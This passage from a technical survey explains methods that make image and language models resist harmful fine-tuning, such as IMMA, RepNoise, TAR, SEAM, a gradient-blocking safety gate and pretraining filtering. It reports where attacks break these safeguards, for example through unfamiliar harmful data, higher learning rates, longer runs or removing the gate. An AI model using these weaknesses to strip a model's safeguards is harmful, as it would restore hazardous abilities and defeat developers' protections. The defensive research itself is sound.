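Zheng and Yeh's clearest test started with copies of Stable Diffusion. In each copy, concept erasure had removed one of ten objects, including a church, a golf ball and a parachute. They used the original model to generate separate sets of pictures for immunization and for relearning with LoRA. They then used an image classifier to check whether the fine-tuned model's pictures showed the erased object.

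After erasure, the classifier recognised the object in an average of 1.3% of pictures. Three passes through the training set with LoRA raised this average to 45.5% in the unprotected models, but only to 2.2% in the models immunized with IMMA. Results varied widely by object. Parachutes came back in 91% of pictures without IMMA and in none with it, while churches still came back in 11.8% with it. The cassette player came back in only 2% of pictures even without IMMA, which left almost nothing to prevent.

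The immunized models also got worse at drawing the nine objects they were not immunized against. Accuracy on these fell from 70.6% to 49.3% on average, and from 63.8% to 25.5% in the model immunized against garbage trucks. Zheng and Yeh acknowledge this limitation, which is serious because a company would be unlikely to release a model that fails at so much of its ordinary work.

### Styles, and what a similarity score can show

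For artistic styles, Zheng and Yeh measured how closely the generated pictures resembled reference pictures, and reported the SGR, the percentage by which immunization lowers that resemblance. They calculated it using three measures of resemblance. The first is one minus LPIPS, so a higher value means the pictures are more alike. The other two compare features that the networks CLIP and DINO extract from the pictures. CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions, while DINO was trained on pictures alone and tends to be more sensitive to the details of a particular object.

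Over eight artists, from Van Gogh to working illustrators, the published scores average 24 by LPIPS, 24 by DINO and 6 by CLIP. That looks modest next to the object test, but the two are hard to compare. Applying the SGR formula to the classifier's accuracy on erased objects gives

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{45.5 - 2.2}{45.5} \times 100 \approx 95$$

For the same ten objects, the SGR is 42 by DINO, 23 by LPIPS and 11 by CLIP. Similarity measures give lower values because even unrelated pictures resemble each other a little. If any two photographs scored at least 0.5 and unprotected fine-tuning reached 0.8, a protection that left the model drawing something completely unrelated would have an SGR of at most 37.5. So a CLIP-based SGR of 6 can accompany a visible difference, and SGRs from different measures shouldn't be compared.

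People could see the difference. Zheng and Yeh showed 30 participants four reference pictures and two generated ones, and asked which of the two was closer to the references in content and quality. All 30 chose the picture from the unprotected model in every comparison. But because participants had to pick one, the result doesn't show whether the other picture would still pass for the artist's work. Shan and colleagues asked artists a question closer to this one when they tested Glaze.

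Stable Diffusion, not the artists, had generated the reference pictures and both sets of 20 training pictures, all from the same prompt. The company's practice pictures and the stranger's were therefore different files but very similar. Ida's real ink drawings could differ far more from anything the company generates.

IMMA was less effective against nudity. Zheng and Yeh used one set of 50 pictures to immunize a model whose developers had erased nudity, and a different set for relearning. They then generated images from 251 other prompts and counted the nudity that an automatic detector found. Relearning brought the unprotected model back to about 40% of the amount that the original Stable Diffusion produced, and the immunized model to about 20%. Immunization thus cut the amount by about half, but someone willing to discard failed images could still use the model to produce nudity.

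### Teaching the model a particular object

In other tests, the fine-tuner teaches the model something new, such as a particular car or chair, from four to six photographs. The table gives the average SGR over ten objects.

| Fine-tuning method | SGR by CLIP | SGR by DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | 9.1 | 36.6 |
| DreamBooth with LoRA | 6.6 | 27.7 |
| DreamBooth | 2.3 | 12.0 |

The order makes sense, since DreamBooth can retrain the protected weights and Textual Inversion can't. Under DreamBooth, the SGR was negative for the chair and the lighthouse, though Zheng and Yeh point out that DreamBooth had failed to learn either of them from the unprotected model.

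In all these tests, the attacker used the same fine-tuning method that the model's developer had simulated when altering the weights. Zheng and Yeh also tested immunized models against a different method. In their example images, a model immunized against DreamBooth resisted Textual Inversion, and the reverse also held.

To check that an immunized model could still learn other objects, Zheng and Yeh taught the same object to an immunized and an unprotected model and measured how similar the resulting pictures were. The relative similarity gap ratio (RSGR) is the percentage by which this similarity is lower for the protected object than for the others. It was positive for all ten objects and all three methods, which Zheng and Yeh take as evidence that IMMA leaves other fine-tuning unharmed. But a positive RSGR shows only that immunization impairs learning of the protected object more than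 learning of the others. If the similarity were 0.3 for the protected object and 0.6 for the others, the RSGR would be 50%, even though 0.6 could already mean that the model learned the other objects much less well.

### IMMA against Mist

Zheng and Yeh also directly compared the two kinds of protection by testing IMMA and Mist on photographs of objects. In their example pictures, both kept Textual Inversion from learning the object. Compressing the training photographs as JPEGs removed Mist's protection but not IMMA's.

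This is an advantage of protecting weights, because compression alters the picture file, where a perturbation is stored, but leaves the company's changes to the model intact. However, IMMA had some help because Zheng and Yeh had included compressed pictures in its rehearsal.

The 30 participants also judged Mist. For seven of the ten objects, most of them preferred the picture made without Mist, so it had a noticeable effect on those seven, whereas the vote on IMMA was unanimous. The CLIP scores were also mixed: Mist worked for a purse and a pair of glasses but not for a car. In other example pictures, Mist failed against DreamBooth, although Liang and Wu had found it effective against DreamBooth on Van Gogh's paintings. Photographs of household objects may be harder for Mist to protect than paintings, or the settings may have differed.

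The comparison is too narrow to settle which approach is better. The scores cover only one fine-tuning method, Textual Inversion, which is the one IMMA does best against. They also cover only objects, whereas Mist's developers had concentrated on paintings. The evidence on compression consists only of example pictures. IMMA's developers also ran the comparison themselves.

### Several concepts at once

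A company would have many artists to protect, and running IMMA once for each of them does cumulative damage to the model. Zheng and Yeh (2024), in *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging*, immunized a model against a car, then a castle, then a guitar, and found that its pictures of other things also got worse. Their method, MIMA, handles all the concepts in every round. It takes one fine-tuning step from the current weights on each concept separately, so three concepts produce three slightly different models. It then merges these models and changes the weights it started from to raise the merged model's loss on all three concepts.

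Simple averaging would dilute the rehearsal, since each concept's training would count for only a third. For the cross-attention matrices that process the caption, MIMA instead looks for a merged matrix W that solves

$$\min_{W}\ \lVert C_{\text{reg}} W - C_{\text{reg}} W_0 \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to}\quad C\,W = O$$

C holds the text features of the protected concepts, and O holds the separately trained models' outputs for those features. C_reg holds the features of ordinary captions, and W₀ is the original matrix. The merged matrix therefore gives exactly the same output for each protected concept as that concept's own fine-tuned model, and almost the same output for ordinary captions as before. The problem has a closed-form solution, so the program can calculate how a change to the released weights would affect the loss after both the simulated training and the merging. MIMA simply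 averages the remaining weights.

The exact match can't hold for an unlimited list of artists, because every added concept imposes more conditions on a matrix of fixed size. Zheng and Yeh tested groups of two and three.

For comparison, MIMA's developers extended IMMA to several concepts in two ways. "Joint" pools the training pictures of all the concepts and simulates DreamBooth fine-tuning on them. "Compose" changes only the cross-attention matrices. On ten groups of erased styles, the SGR averaged over the three similarity measures was about 24 for MIMA, 13 for Compose and 5 for Joint. The gap was smaller for newly taught objects, with roughly 13 for MIMA, 6 for Compose and 9 for Joint. Those figures average four fine-tuning methods used on the same immunized model. This is a harder test than IMMA's, because MIMA doesn't simulate a particular method.

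The next table shows classifier accuracy for erased objects, in per cent, with IMMA's earlier result in the first row. The figures for three objects are averages over three groups.

| Protection | Objects protected | Protected objects after LoRA, without protection | Protected objects after LoRA, with protection | Other objects before immunization | Other objects after immunization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
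| IMMA | 1 | 45.5 | 2.2 | 70.6 | 49.3 |
| Joint | 3 | 39.0 | 15.6 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| Compose | 3 | 39.0 | 17.6 | 81.7 | 78.7 |
| MIMA | 3 | 39.0 | 1.4 | 81.7 | 77.1 |

MIMA appears to block three objects as thoroughly as IMMA blocks one, with less than a quarter of the harm to other objects. Its blocking is impressive and far more thorough than that of IMMA's two extensions. The reduced harm is harder to credit to MIMA, because Joint, which is essentially IMMA with pooled pictures, did no harm to other objects in this experiment. The experiment also started from a model altered by a different erasure method, which probably explains some of the improvement. Zheng and Yeh ran each configuration once, so the effect of chance is unknown.

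### Training on safe pictures as well

IMMA does not train the model to keep drawing other things well. *GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) adds this training. It keeps IMMA's two levels, but the inner step trains the model on safe pictures with the ordinary loss instead of simulating harmful fine-tuning. The outer step then degrades the model's ability to draw the harmful concept. Because GIFT doesn't simulate fine-tuning, its developers don't have to guess which method someone will use.

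Without a rehearsal, they need another way to keep the concept from coming back, and raising the loss is not enough. A network passes its input through many layers, and the output can't contain more information about the input than the layers before it do. In terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another,

$$\text{MI}(x;\, z) \ \ge\ \text{MI}(x;\, y)$$

where x is the harmful picture with its caption, z an intermediate layer's activity and y the output. Raising the loss spoils y but may leave z intact, so that a little fine-tuning can reconnect the two. GIFT borrows a technique from language models called representation noising, which pushes the intermediate activity for harmful pictures towards random noise with the same mean and spread. The outer step minimises

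$$L_{\text{immunize}} = L_{\text{max}} + \beta\, L_{\text{noise}}$$

Here L_max is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed, L_noise is the distance between the activity and the noise, and β sets the balance between the two terms.

Abdalla and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why their two levels should work better than adding all the losses together. An immunization step taken just after a safe-training step contains an extra term, which depends on how the immunization loss curves in the direction of the safe training. They say this term keeps the two goals from working against each other. It may help, but it arises whenever training alternates between two losses. A simpler explanation for GIFT's results is that it trains on 500 safe pictures for each protected object, while IMMA trains on none.

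GIFT's developers tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 26 objects, ten artistic styles and pornographic images, mostly using DreamBooth as the attack, and reported the results mainly as charts and example pictures. For protected objects, similarity scores after fine-tuning generally lay between those of the undefended model and those of IMMA, so GIFT blocks harmful fine-tuning somewhat less than IMMA does. For safe objects, GIFT's scores stayed close to the undefended model's, while IMMA's were much lower. This is consistent with the doubt about the RSGR, which had been positive throughout for IMMA.

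GIFT's weaker blocking showed in a test with Van Gogh's style. Abdalla and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 20 generated images in the style and asked it for a cat in that style. The model whose only protection was erasing the style recovered it almost at once, while IMMA's model produced noise throughout. GIFT's model produced noise for about 600 steps and then began to reproduce its training pictures, without the cat. It had memorised some of them but had not learned to paint new subjects in the style. If the same happened with Ida's drawings, the stranger would get near-copies of pictures already on her website instead of a book cover.

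The erased model again quickly relearned to generate pornographic images. IMMA prevented this but also damaged the model's ability to learn harmless concepts. With GIFT, the model produced noisy or failed images for harmful prompts but could still learn safe concepts. Oddly, further training on a harmless prompt about a barn and mountains improved both the safe images and the resistance to harmful training. Abdalla and colleagues don't explain why. They also acknowledge that results may be worse for safe subjects that look like the harmful one, and that GIFT handles only one concept at a time.

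### Holding out for longer

IMMA's simulated attacker takes one step per round, and MIMA's scores for newly taught objects come from the fortieth step of fine-tuning. A real attacker can continue for thousands of steps. Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics*, make this their main objection to earlier methods. Their method, CLAMP, tries to make each harmful update smaller than the one before, so that training stalls however long it runs.

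The arithmetic behind the idea is that of a geometric series. If the first update moves the weights by a distance d and each later one is at most ρ times as long as the last, with ρ below 1, then the total distance is at most

$$d + \rho d + \rho^2 d + \dots = \frac{d}{1-\rho}$$

With d = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the weights can never move more than 10 units, even after a million steps. Such a bound lets a developer simulate a short run and draw some conclusions about a very long one.

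Shrinking updates alone don't protect a model. In the earlier example with a single weight, the fine-tuner's steps were 2 units, then 1.6, and so on, each 0.8 times the last. They add up to 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10, which is the distance from −7 back to 3. Most successful training slows down like this as it nears its goal. To protect the model, the steps must add up to less than the fine-tuner needs, so CLAMP minimises the fine-tuner's predicted improvement over the whole run, from the first step to infinity. It also shapes the curvature of the loss along the directions that harmful training would follow. Calculating the curvature in every direction would require a table with as many entries as the square of the number of weights, so CLAMP estimates it only along those directions.

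Sarker and colleagues call the effect local, meaning that the bound applies only while the weights stay in the region where updates shrink. Someone fine-tuning the released model need not keep them there. The researchers report that CLAMP withstands long fine-tuning in image classifiers, image generators and language models, while the models remain useful and open to harmless fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues, one of whom also helped develop CLAMP, report figures for individual artists. Before changing the attack, they ran the methods in their original configurations. Over five artists, the SGR averaged across the three similarity measures was about 20 for IMMA and about 30 for CLAMP. The IMMA figure is close to the one calculated from Zheng and Yeh's own scores for the same five artists. CLAMP scored higher than IMMA for Tyler Edlin, Thomas Kinkade and Kelly McKernan, and the two were nearly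 equal for Van Gogh and Kilian Eng. MIMA averaged 21 over four groups of artists, slightly below its developers' figure for styles.

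## Developers' experiments with altered language-model weights

A language model generates text by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its training loss is high when it gives a low probability to the token that follows. Harmful fine-tuning lowers that loss on harmful text, and a developer who wants to prevent this faces the same nested problem as in IMMA. Researchers began working on this problem a year before IMMA, with a much smaller model.

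### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, wanted a person with a harmful purpose to gain nothing from the released weights compared with starting from random ones. They call this task blocking. For a harmful task with n training examples, D_n, they define the advantage of the released weights as

$$\mathcal{E}_n(\theta) = \max_{f}\ M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f}\ M\big(f(\theta_r, D_n)\big)$$

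M is the accuracy, f is a way of fine-tuning, and θ_r is a set of random weights. If the best attempt reaches 80% from the released weights and 65% from random ones, the advantage is 15 points. Blocking succeeds when the advantage is zero or less. Taking the maximum over f counts only the best of many attempts, which is the one a real attacker would use.

Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) simulates harmful fine-tuning during training, as IMMA later did, but over several steps at a time. It also trains the model on its intended task to preserve its other abilities. Over successive rounds, it tunes the simulated attack's learning rate and output layer to strengthen the attack.

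Henderson and colleagues also had to stop MLAC from training the model to answer every yes-or-no question wrongly. That is the easiest way to give the attacker a high loss, but anyone can undo it by reversing the answers. MLAC therefore lets the simulated attacker rescale or flip the model's answers before measuring the loss.

The test used BERT-tiny, a very small text classifier, and a collection of professional biographies. The proper task was to identify each person's profession, and the blocked task was to identify their gender. The researchers replaced every pronoun with "they" or "their", because otherwise even a model with random starting weights passed 90% accuracy on gender after ten examples. Attackers tried 50 fine-tuning configurations on datasets of various sizes and did about as well starting from the protected weights as from random ones. A simpler method without simulated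 fine-tuning gave no protection. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to resist attackers who trained for up to 1,000 steps.

The result was encouraging, but classifying biographies is very different from generating text. The experiment also tested only one legitimate task, which MLAC had already trained the model to do, so it doesn't show that honest users could fine-tune the model for other tasks.

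### Turning harmful representations into noise

Representation noising, or RepNoise, is the method that GIFT later borrowed for images. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, combined three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{harmless}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{noise}} - \beta\, L_{\text{harmful}}$$

Lowering L_harmless preserves the model's ordinary abilities. The other two terms serve the same purpose as in GIFT, but here they apply to harmful text. The constants α and β set the balance among the three terms.

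*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) connects RepNoise with a finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning often adds only a thin "wrapper" around what a model can already do. If so, an attacker only has to remove the wrapper. Rosati and colleagues found some support for this in their own models. Without the noise term, training changed mainly the last layers, whereas RepNoise changed layers throughout the network. When they froze the earliest layers during RepNoise training, the protection disappeared.

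The developers tested the method on Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using harmful questions and answers from the BeaverTails dataset. A classifier scored the model's answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The table gives the scores for the weakest and strongest of six attacks, which differed in learning rate and number of harmful examples.

| Protection | Before attack | After weakest attack | After strongest attack |
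|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Additional safety training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Vaccine | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| RepNoise without the noise term | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| Security Vectors | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

RepNoise barely reduced the model's ordinary abilities. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 46% to 45%. The protected model also learned five harmless writing tasks as well as the original did. After it was trained on one of those tasks, however, an attack raised its harmfulness score to 0.27, compared with 0.08 for the same attack before that training. Ordinary fine-tuning may therefore unintentionally weaken the protection.

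The method's main weakness is its dependence on the defender's examples. Rosati and colleagues left some categories of harm, such as violence or privacy violations, out of the protective training, and the model still resisted attacks that used them, but those categories came from the same dataset as the training examples. Fine-tuning on a different set of harmful questions broke the protection, and a defense trained on harmful answers did not protect against fine-tuning on toxic text. Attacks with higher learning rates and more data also succeeded. Rosati and colleagues concede that defenders are unlikely to have examples that overlap much with an attacker's.

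### TAR, step by step

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied simulated fine-tuning to the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), is mainly used to prevent access to hazardous knowledge.

TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard. The developer assigns each token in hazardous text a fixed random direction and trains the model until its internal activity points in that direction. This safeguard alone lowered accuracy on biosecurity questions from 70.5% to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning attacks raised it back to 61.6% on average.

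The rest of the training makes the safeguard harder to remove. It runs for 750 rounds, each starting with a simulated attack of 64 fine-tuning steps on hazardous text. The program measures how well the safeguard is holding at intervals during the attack, so one simulated attack represents attacks of many lengths.

The program must then calculate how to change the starting weights. An exact calculation would trace each starting weight's effect through all 64 steps, which takes too much memory. TAR instead uses the approximation that the attack would shift the weights by the same amount from a slightly different start. For example, if the attack moves one weight from 2 to 2.5 and the safeguard would hold better at 2.6, TAR raises the starting value slightly above 2. This approximation is crude, but it makes the method feasible on eight data-centre graphics cards.

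Each update also has to preserve the model's other abilities. The full objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)\rVert^2\big]$$

L_TR measures how badly the safeguard fails after an attack. In the second half, x is harmless text, L_LM is the ordinary loss on it, and the squared term keeps the model's internal activity, h_θ, close to h_0, its activity before this stage of training. The two λ values set how much each half counts.

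The choice of L_TR turned out to matter a great deal. MLAC had used the attacker's own loss with the sign reversed. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried that, the attacker's loss shot up in the first few steps and then came down again, much as in the earlier example with a single weight. They used entropy instead, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible tokens:

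$$L_{\text{TR}} = \sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

This is the entropy with its sign reversed, so lowering it spreads probability more evenly across tokens. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an even spread has a loss of ln 100,000, about 11.5, whatever token comes next. Because entropy has a ceiling, training can't meet the objective with one enormous value at the start and has to keep the spread close to even throughout the simulated attack. In one test attack of 1,000 steps, the attacker's loss never fell below 7. The same attack recovered the knowledge in fewer than 20 steps when used against an older unlearning method.

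### What TAR achieved and what it cost

The main test used the WMDP benchmark, 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge close to the hazardous material, but not the material itself. Tamirisa and colleagues ran up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, each for 500 steps by default. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with post-attack figures averaged over all the attacks. The last two columns give accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects before any attack. RMU is an earlier unlearning method.

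| Hazardous subject | No protection | RMU after attack | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | Other subjects, no protection | Other subjects, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

TAR resisted attacks far better than RMU, but it lowered scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 points. A developer can choose to put less weight on tamper resistance. With this setting, the biosecurity model scored 62.5% on other subjects, but its average biosecurity score after attack rose to 39.9%.

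The averages also overstate the protection, because an attacker needs only one method that works. Henderson and colleagues' definition therefore uses the attacker's best attempt. TAR's resistance varied against methods that need little compute, such as LoRA, and against some learning rates unlike those in its training. After the researchers added a kind of attack that had broken an earlier version to the simulated attacks, accuracy following that attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. Developers can thus patch a known weakness, but they have to find it before release.

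Tamirisa and colleagues first claimed in their abstract that TAR resisted thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the version they published in 2025 claims only hundreds. Qi and colleagues had found that the result at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the attacker's examples. The original tests missed this because a bug made the data-shuffling program ignore the researchers' random seeds, so the test attacks used orders that had already appeared in TAR's training. After the correction, resistance held consistently for 500 steps and varied beyond that. Tamirisa and colleagues also found hazardous text in their supposedly harmless training data, removed it and retrained the models. Resisting 500 real steps after training against only 64 simulated ones is still a considerable achievement, though an attacker may well be able to run more.

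TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. Here L_TR rewards a model that still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer after the simulated attack. After attacking each model, the researchers elicited harmful answers 72.5% of the time from the ordinary Llama 3 and 63.9% of the time from the TAR version (the paper's text gives 61.7%). The protected model was also much worse at conversation, with its score falling from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

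Users could still fine-tune a protected model for harmless purposes. Training a biosecurity-protected model on economics texts raised its accuracy on economics from 59.7% to 64.7% and recovered little of the hazardous knowledge. Attacks that failed to recover that knowledge often damaged the model's other abilities. Tamirisa and colleagues accept this damage because they consider preserving those abilities the attacker's responsibility. However, they warn that a well-meaning user whose data happened to include hazardous text could end up with a poor model.

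### Making the damage deliberate

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) makes that side effect the goal. Its method, SEAM, alters the weights so that harmful training ruins the model's general ability.

Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful text and g_b the gradient on harmless text. SEAM trains the model to make them point in opposite directions, by lowering the cosine of the angle between them:

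$$L_{\text{sd}} = \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradients of its harmful and harmless losses are g_a = (3, 0) and g_b = (−2, 1), which have a cosine of about −0.9. If an attacker moves the weights against g_a by (−0.3, 0), then to a first approximation the harmful loss falls by 0.9 and the harmless loss rises by 0.6. As long as the two gradients stay opposed, further harmful training makes the model worse at harmless tasks.

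A short attack might stop before doing much damage. SEAM therefore adds a term that raises the loss on harmful answers, so the attacker needs more steps, and a second term that trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Lowering L_sd directly would require second derivatives for billions of weights. Wang and colleagues estimate these derivatives by moving the weights slightly and measuring how the gradients change.

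On Llama 2, the protected model averaged 50.8% on four general tests, compared with 51.6% for the original, and learned ordinary tasks about as well. The researchers varied the learning rate, the amount of data and the fine-tuning method, and counted an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeded 10% while general ability stayed above 30%. None of these attacks succeeded. The model still refused after weak attacks and produced uninformative text after strong ones. When the researchers removed the L_sd term, the model kept its general ability under attack, so L_sd causes the collapse.

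A separate test used kinds of harm left out of SEAM's training. The strongest attack caused the intended collapse, with harmfulness falling to zero and general ability to 26.6%. After the mildest attack, harmfulness was 11.7% and general ability 49.7%. That attack succeeded by the researchers' own criterion, although harmfulness reached 27.1% in the unprotected model. The protection falls short when the attack is too weak to damage the model much and the defender's examples don't quite cover the harm.

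SEAM seems to serve honest users better than TAR. When a fifth of the training data was harmful and the rest harmless, the protected model's harmfulness rose only to 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the original model, and its general ability held steady. Training on sensitive but innocent questions also reduced how often it wrongly refused them.

The deterrent is weaker for a downloaded model than the word "self-destructive" suggests. Wang and colleagues report that a collapsed model is extremely hard to restore, but the attacker still has the original file and can start again with a different approach, so a failed attempt wastes only one training run. SEAM withstood the attacks adapted to it that the researchers tried, but they leave for future work attacks that pursue one harmful task while preserving the model's capabilities, which is the obvious goal for a determined attacker.

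Other teams have pursued related ideas. CTRAP trains the model to repeat a fixed token after simulated harmful training, while SDD makes good answers less likely after such training. Token Buncher addresses harmful reinforcement learning, in which an attacker rewards outputs instead of supplying examples to copy.

### When the provider runs the fine-tuning

Much of the research on language models concerns fine-tuning as a service, in which the company keeps the weights on its own servers and trains the model on examples that a customer uploads. The company can inspect the examples, mix in refusals, limit how much the weights change or repair the model afterwards. None of these measures restricts someone who has downloaded the weights and chooses their own training program.

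Security Vectors, which appears in the RepNoise comparison above, belongs to this group. It trains a small add-on on harmful data and keeps it attached and unchanged during the customer's fine-tuning. This is meant to make the model behave as if it had already learned the harmful task, so that fine-tuning changes it little. The method's good score against the weakest attack depends on the attacker leaving the add-on in place, which a company can ensure on its own servers.

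Researchers disagree about how to classify Vaccine and related methods. Vaccine trains a model to keep giving safe answers while its internal activity is disturbed, in the hope that the answers will also survive the disturbance from harmful training. Targeted Vaccine does this only in selected layers. Booster looks for weights from which a harmful training step makes little progress. All three alter the model before anyone fine-tunes it, so Wang and colleagues and *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* class them as defences that also apply to open weights. Rosati and colleagues, however, group Vaccine with methods that assume control over the fine-tuning.

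The measurements support the narrower view. In Rosati and colleagues' test, Vaccine roughly halved the effect of the weakest attack and did nothing against the strongest. Wang and colleagues suggest that Booster has a better record on services because it separates the gradients of harmful and harmless examples. This helps when a customer's upload is mostly harmless with a few harmful examples mixed in, but someone training at home can use only harmful examples.

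### A gate that the user must not remove

In *Gradient Immunity* (August 2026), Huang, Zeng and colleagues add a small block, the Unidirectional Safety Gate, after the model's last main layer. The block lets the model's computations pass forward unchanged but stops harmful examples from sending a gradient back to the earlier layers, so training on those examples doesn't change those layers.

To build it, the provider runs harmful examples through the model and records the resulting activity, a list of numbers h for each token. It then looks for directions in which none of these lists extends, and collects them in a matrix W, so that hW = 0 for every recorded example. If the harmful lists were (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0), W would pick out the third number. An ordinary list such as (1, 1, 2) has something there and so gives a non-zero result. The gate's main layer computes

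$$O(h) = (h W h^{\top})\, h$$

Every term in this layer's gradient contains hW, which is zero for the recorded harmful examples, so the gradient is also zero for them. For the ordinary list above, hWhᵀ is 4, and the layer outputs four times h. A second layer, the inverse adapter, divides by that factor to recover h.

The exact version is flawed because it turns a harmful list into all zeros, and no adapter can recover the list. It also works for only tens of harmful examples, because a larger collection leaves no unused direction. Huang and colleagues therefore use an approximate W and a gate that sets the gradient to zero whenever the ratio ‖hW‖/‖h‖ is at or below a threshold, and lets it through otherwise. The gate probably does all the blocking in this practical version because, by the chain rule, an adapter that exactly undoes the layer's effect on h also undoes its effect on the gradient.

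The researchers protected two models, Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, fine-tuned them on three harmful datasets, and measured the share of harmful requests each model then answered. On one dataset, fine-tuning raised this share from 1% to 74% in the unprotected Llama model. The share after fine-tuning was 62% with Booster, 8% with RepNoise, and 0% with Antibody, a recent method that weakens harmful gradients. On Qwen, the share reached 53% with RepNoise, so RepNoise's protection depends heavily on the model. With the gate, fine-tuning left the share unchanged in all six combinations of model and dataset.

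The perfect record confirms only that the gate works as designed on examples the provider already has. On two of the datasets, the researchers used the same 100 examples to build the gate and to attack the model. On the third, they set the threshold high enough to block all the harmful reference examples. If the gate blocks every example, the layers before it receive no update, so the model does not change. Huang and colleagues found that unfamiliar harmful examples from the same dataset also tend to have low ratios, but they acknowledge that any examples getting past the gate can gradually break it. The strict threshold also blocked some honest users' data. On the hardest dataset, it let through only 79% of harmless examples for Qwen and 69% for Llama, and the model would have learned nothing from the rest.

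Huang and colleagues assume throughout that the gate stays in place. They call their setting a partially protected open-weight release, in which users can train most of the weights while the provider locks a small part by freezing it, encrypting it or fusing it with neighbouring computations. They exclude attacks that delete, bypass, replace or retrain the locked part, arguing that these require far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning.

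It is doubtful that freezing or encryption can protect the gate once a user has downloaded the full model. Freezing is an instruction to the training program, and the user decides which program to run. Encryption helps only if the user's computer can run the model without giving the user access to the decrypted part, which requires special hardware or a provider that stays involved. Another weakness is that the model doesn't need the gate to work well. In tests with 500 harmless inputs, the inverse adapter never changed the model's top choice of token. RepNoise, TAR and SEAM at least spread their changes through weights that the model uses.

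Fusing the gate with neighbouring layers might make it hard to remove. Huang and colleagues propose this as one plausible way to meet their assumption, but their experiments test only attacks that leave the gate in place. Until someone measures how hard the gate is to remove, it is better suited to a service that controls part of the model than to weights that anyone can modify.

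## Experiments in leaving harmful material out of pretraining

RepNoise, TAR and SEAM start from a finished model and try to make an ability it already has hard to recover. A developer can also act during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns most of what it knows from a large, general collection of data. If the developer removes material on a hazardous subject from that collection, the finished model should have no hidden ability for fine-tuning to restore. Concordia AI and Z.AI (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned. A fine-tuner has to find the missing material and teach it to the model.

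This filtering changes the developer's dataset and leaves published works as they are. If the company in the earlier example filtered out Ida's drawings, they would stay on her website without a perturbation, but the company wouldn't train on them. Ida can't do this herself, and the company has to do it before training the model.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the main test on language models in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and filtered out text related to biological threats for some of them. The models had the same design and amount of training text, so differences in their knowledge come from the filter.

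The filter has two stages. First, a blocklist flags any document containing at least two of its terms. According to EleutherAI's account of *Deep Ignorance*, the list has about 6,000 terms, and about 90% of more than 400 million documents passed without further checks. Then a small classifier reads the flagged documents and restores the harmless ones. Running it took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens, where it roughly halved the number of documents removed.

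O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with the biosecurity questions from WMDP, the benchmark that TAR's developers used. They found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version of the test, in which the model never sees the choices side by side. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

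The researchers then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the filtered subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected after pretraining by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the internal activity that hazardous text produces in a model. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

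Adding false information did not help. The researchers had a language model rewrite the biology papers with errors and mixed the altered papers into the last stage of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because even wrong biology taught them enough vocabulary to guess well.

### The price of the missing data

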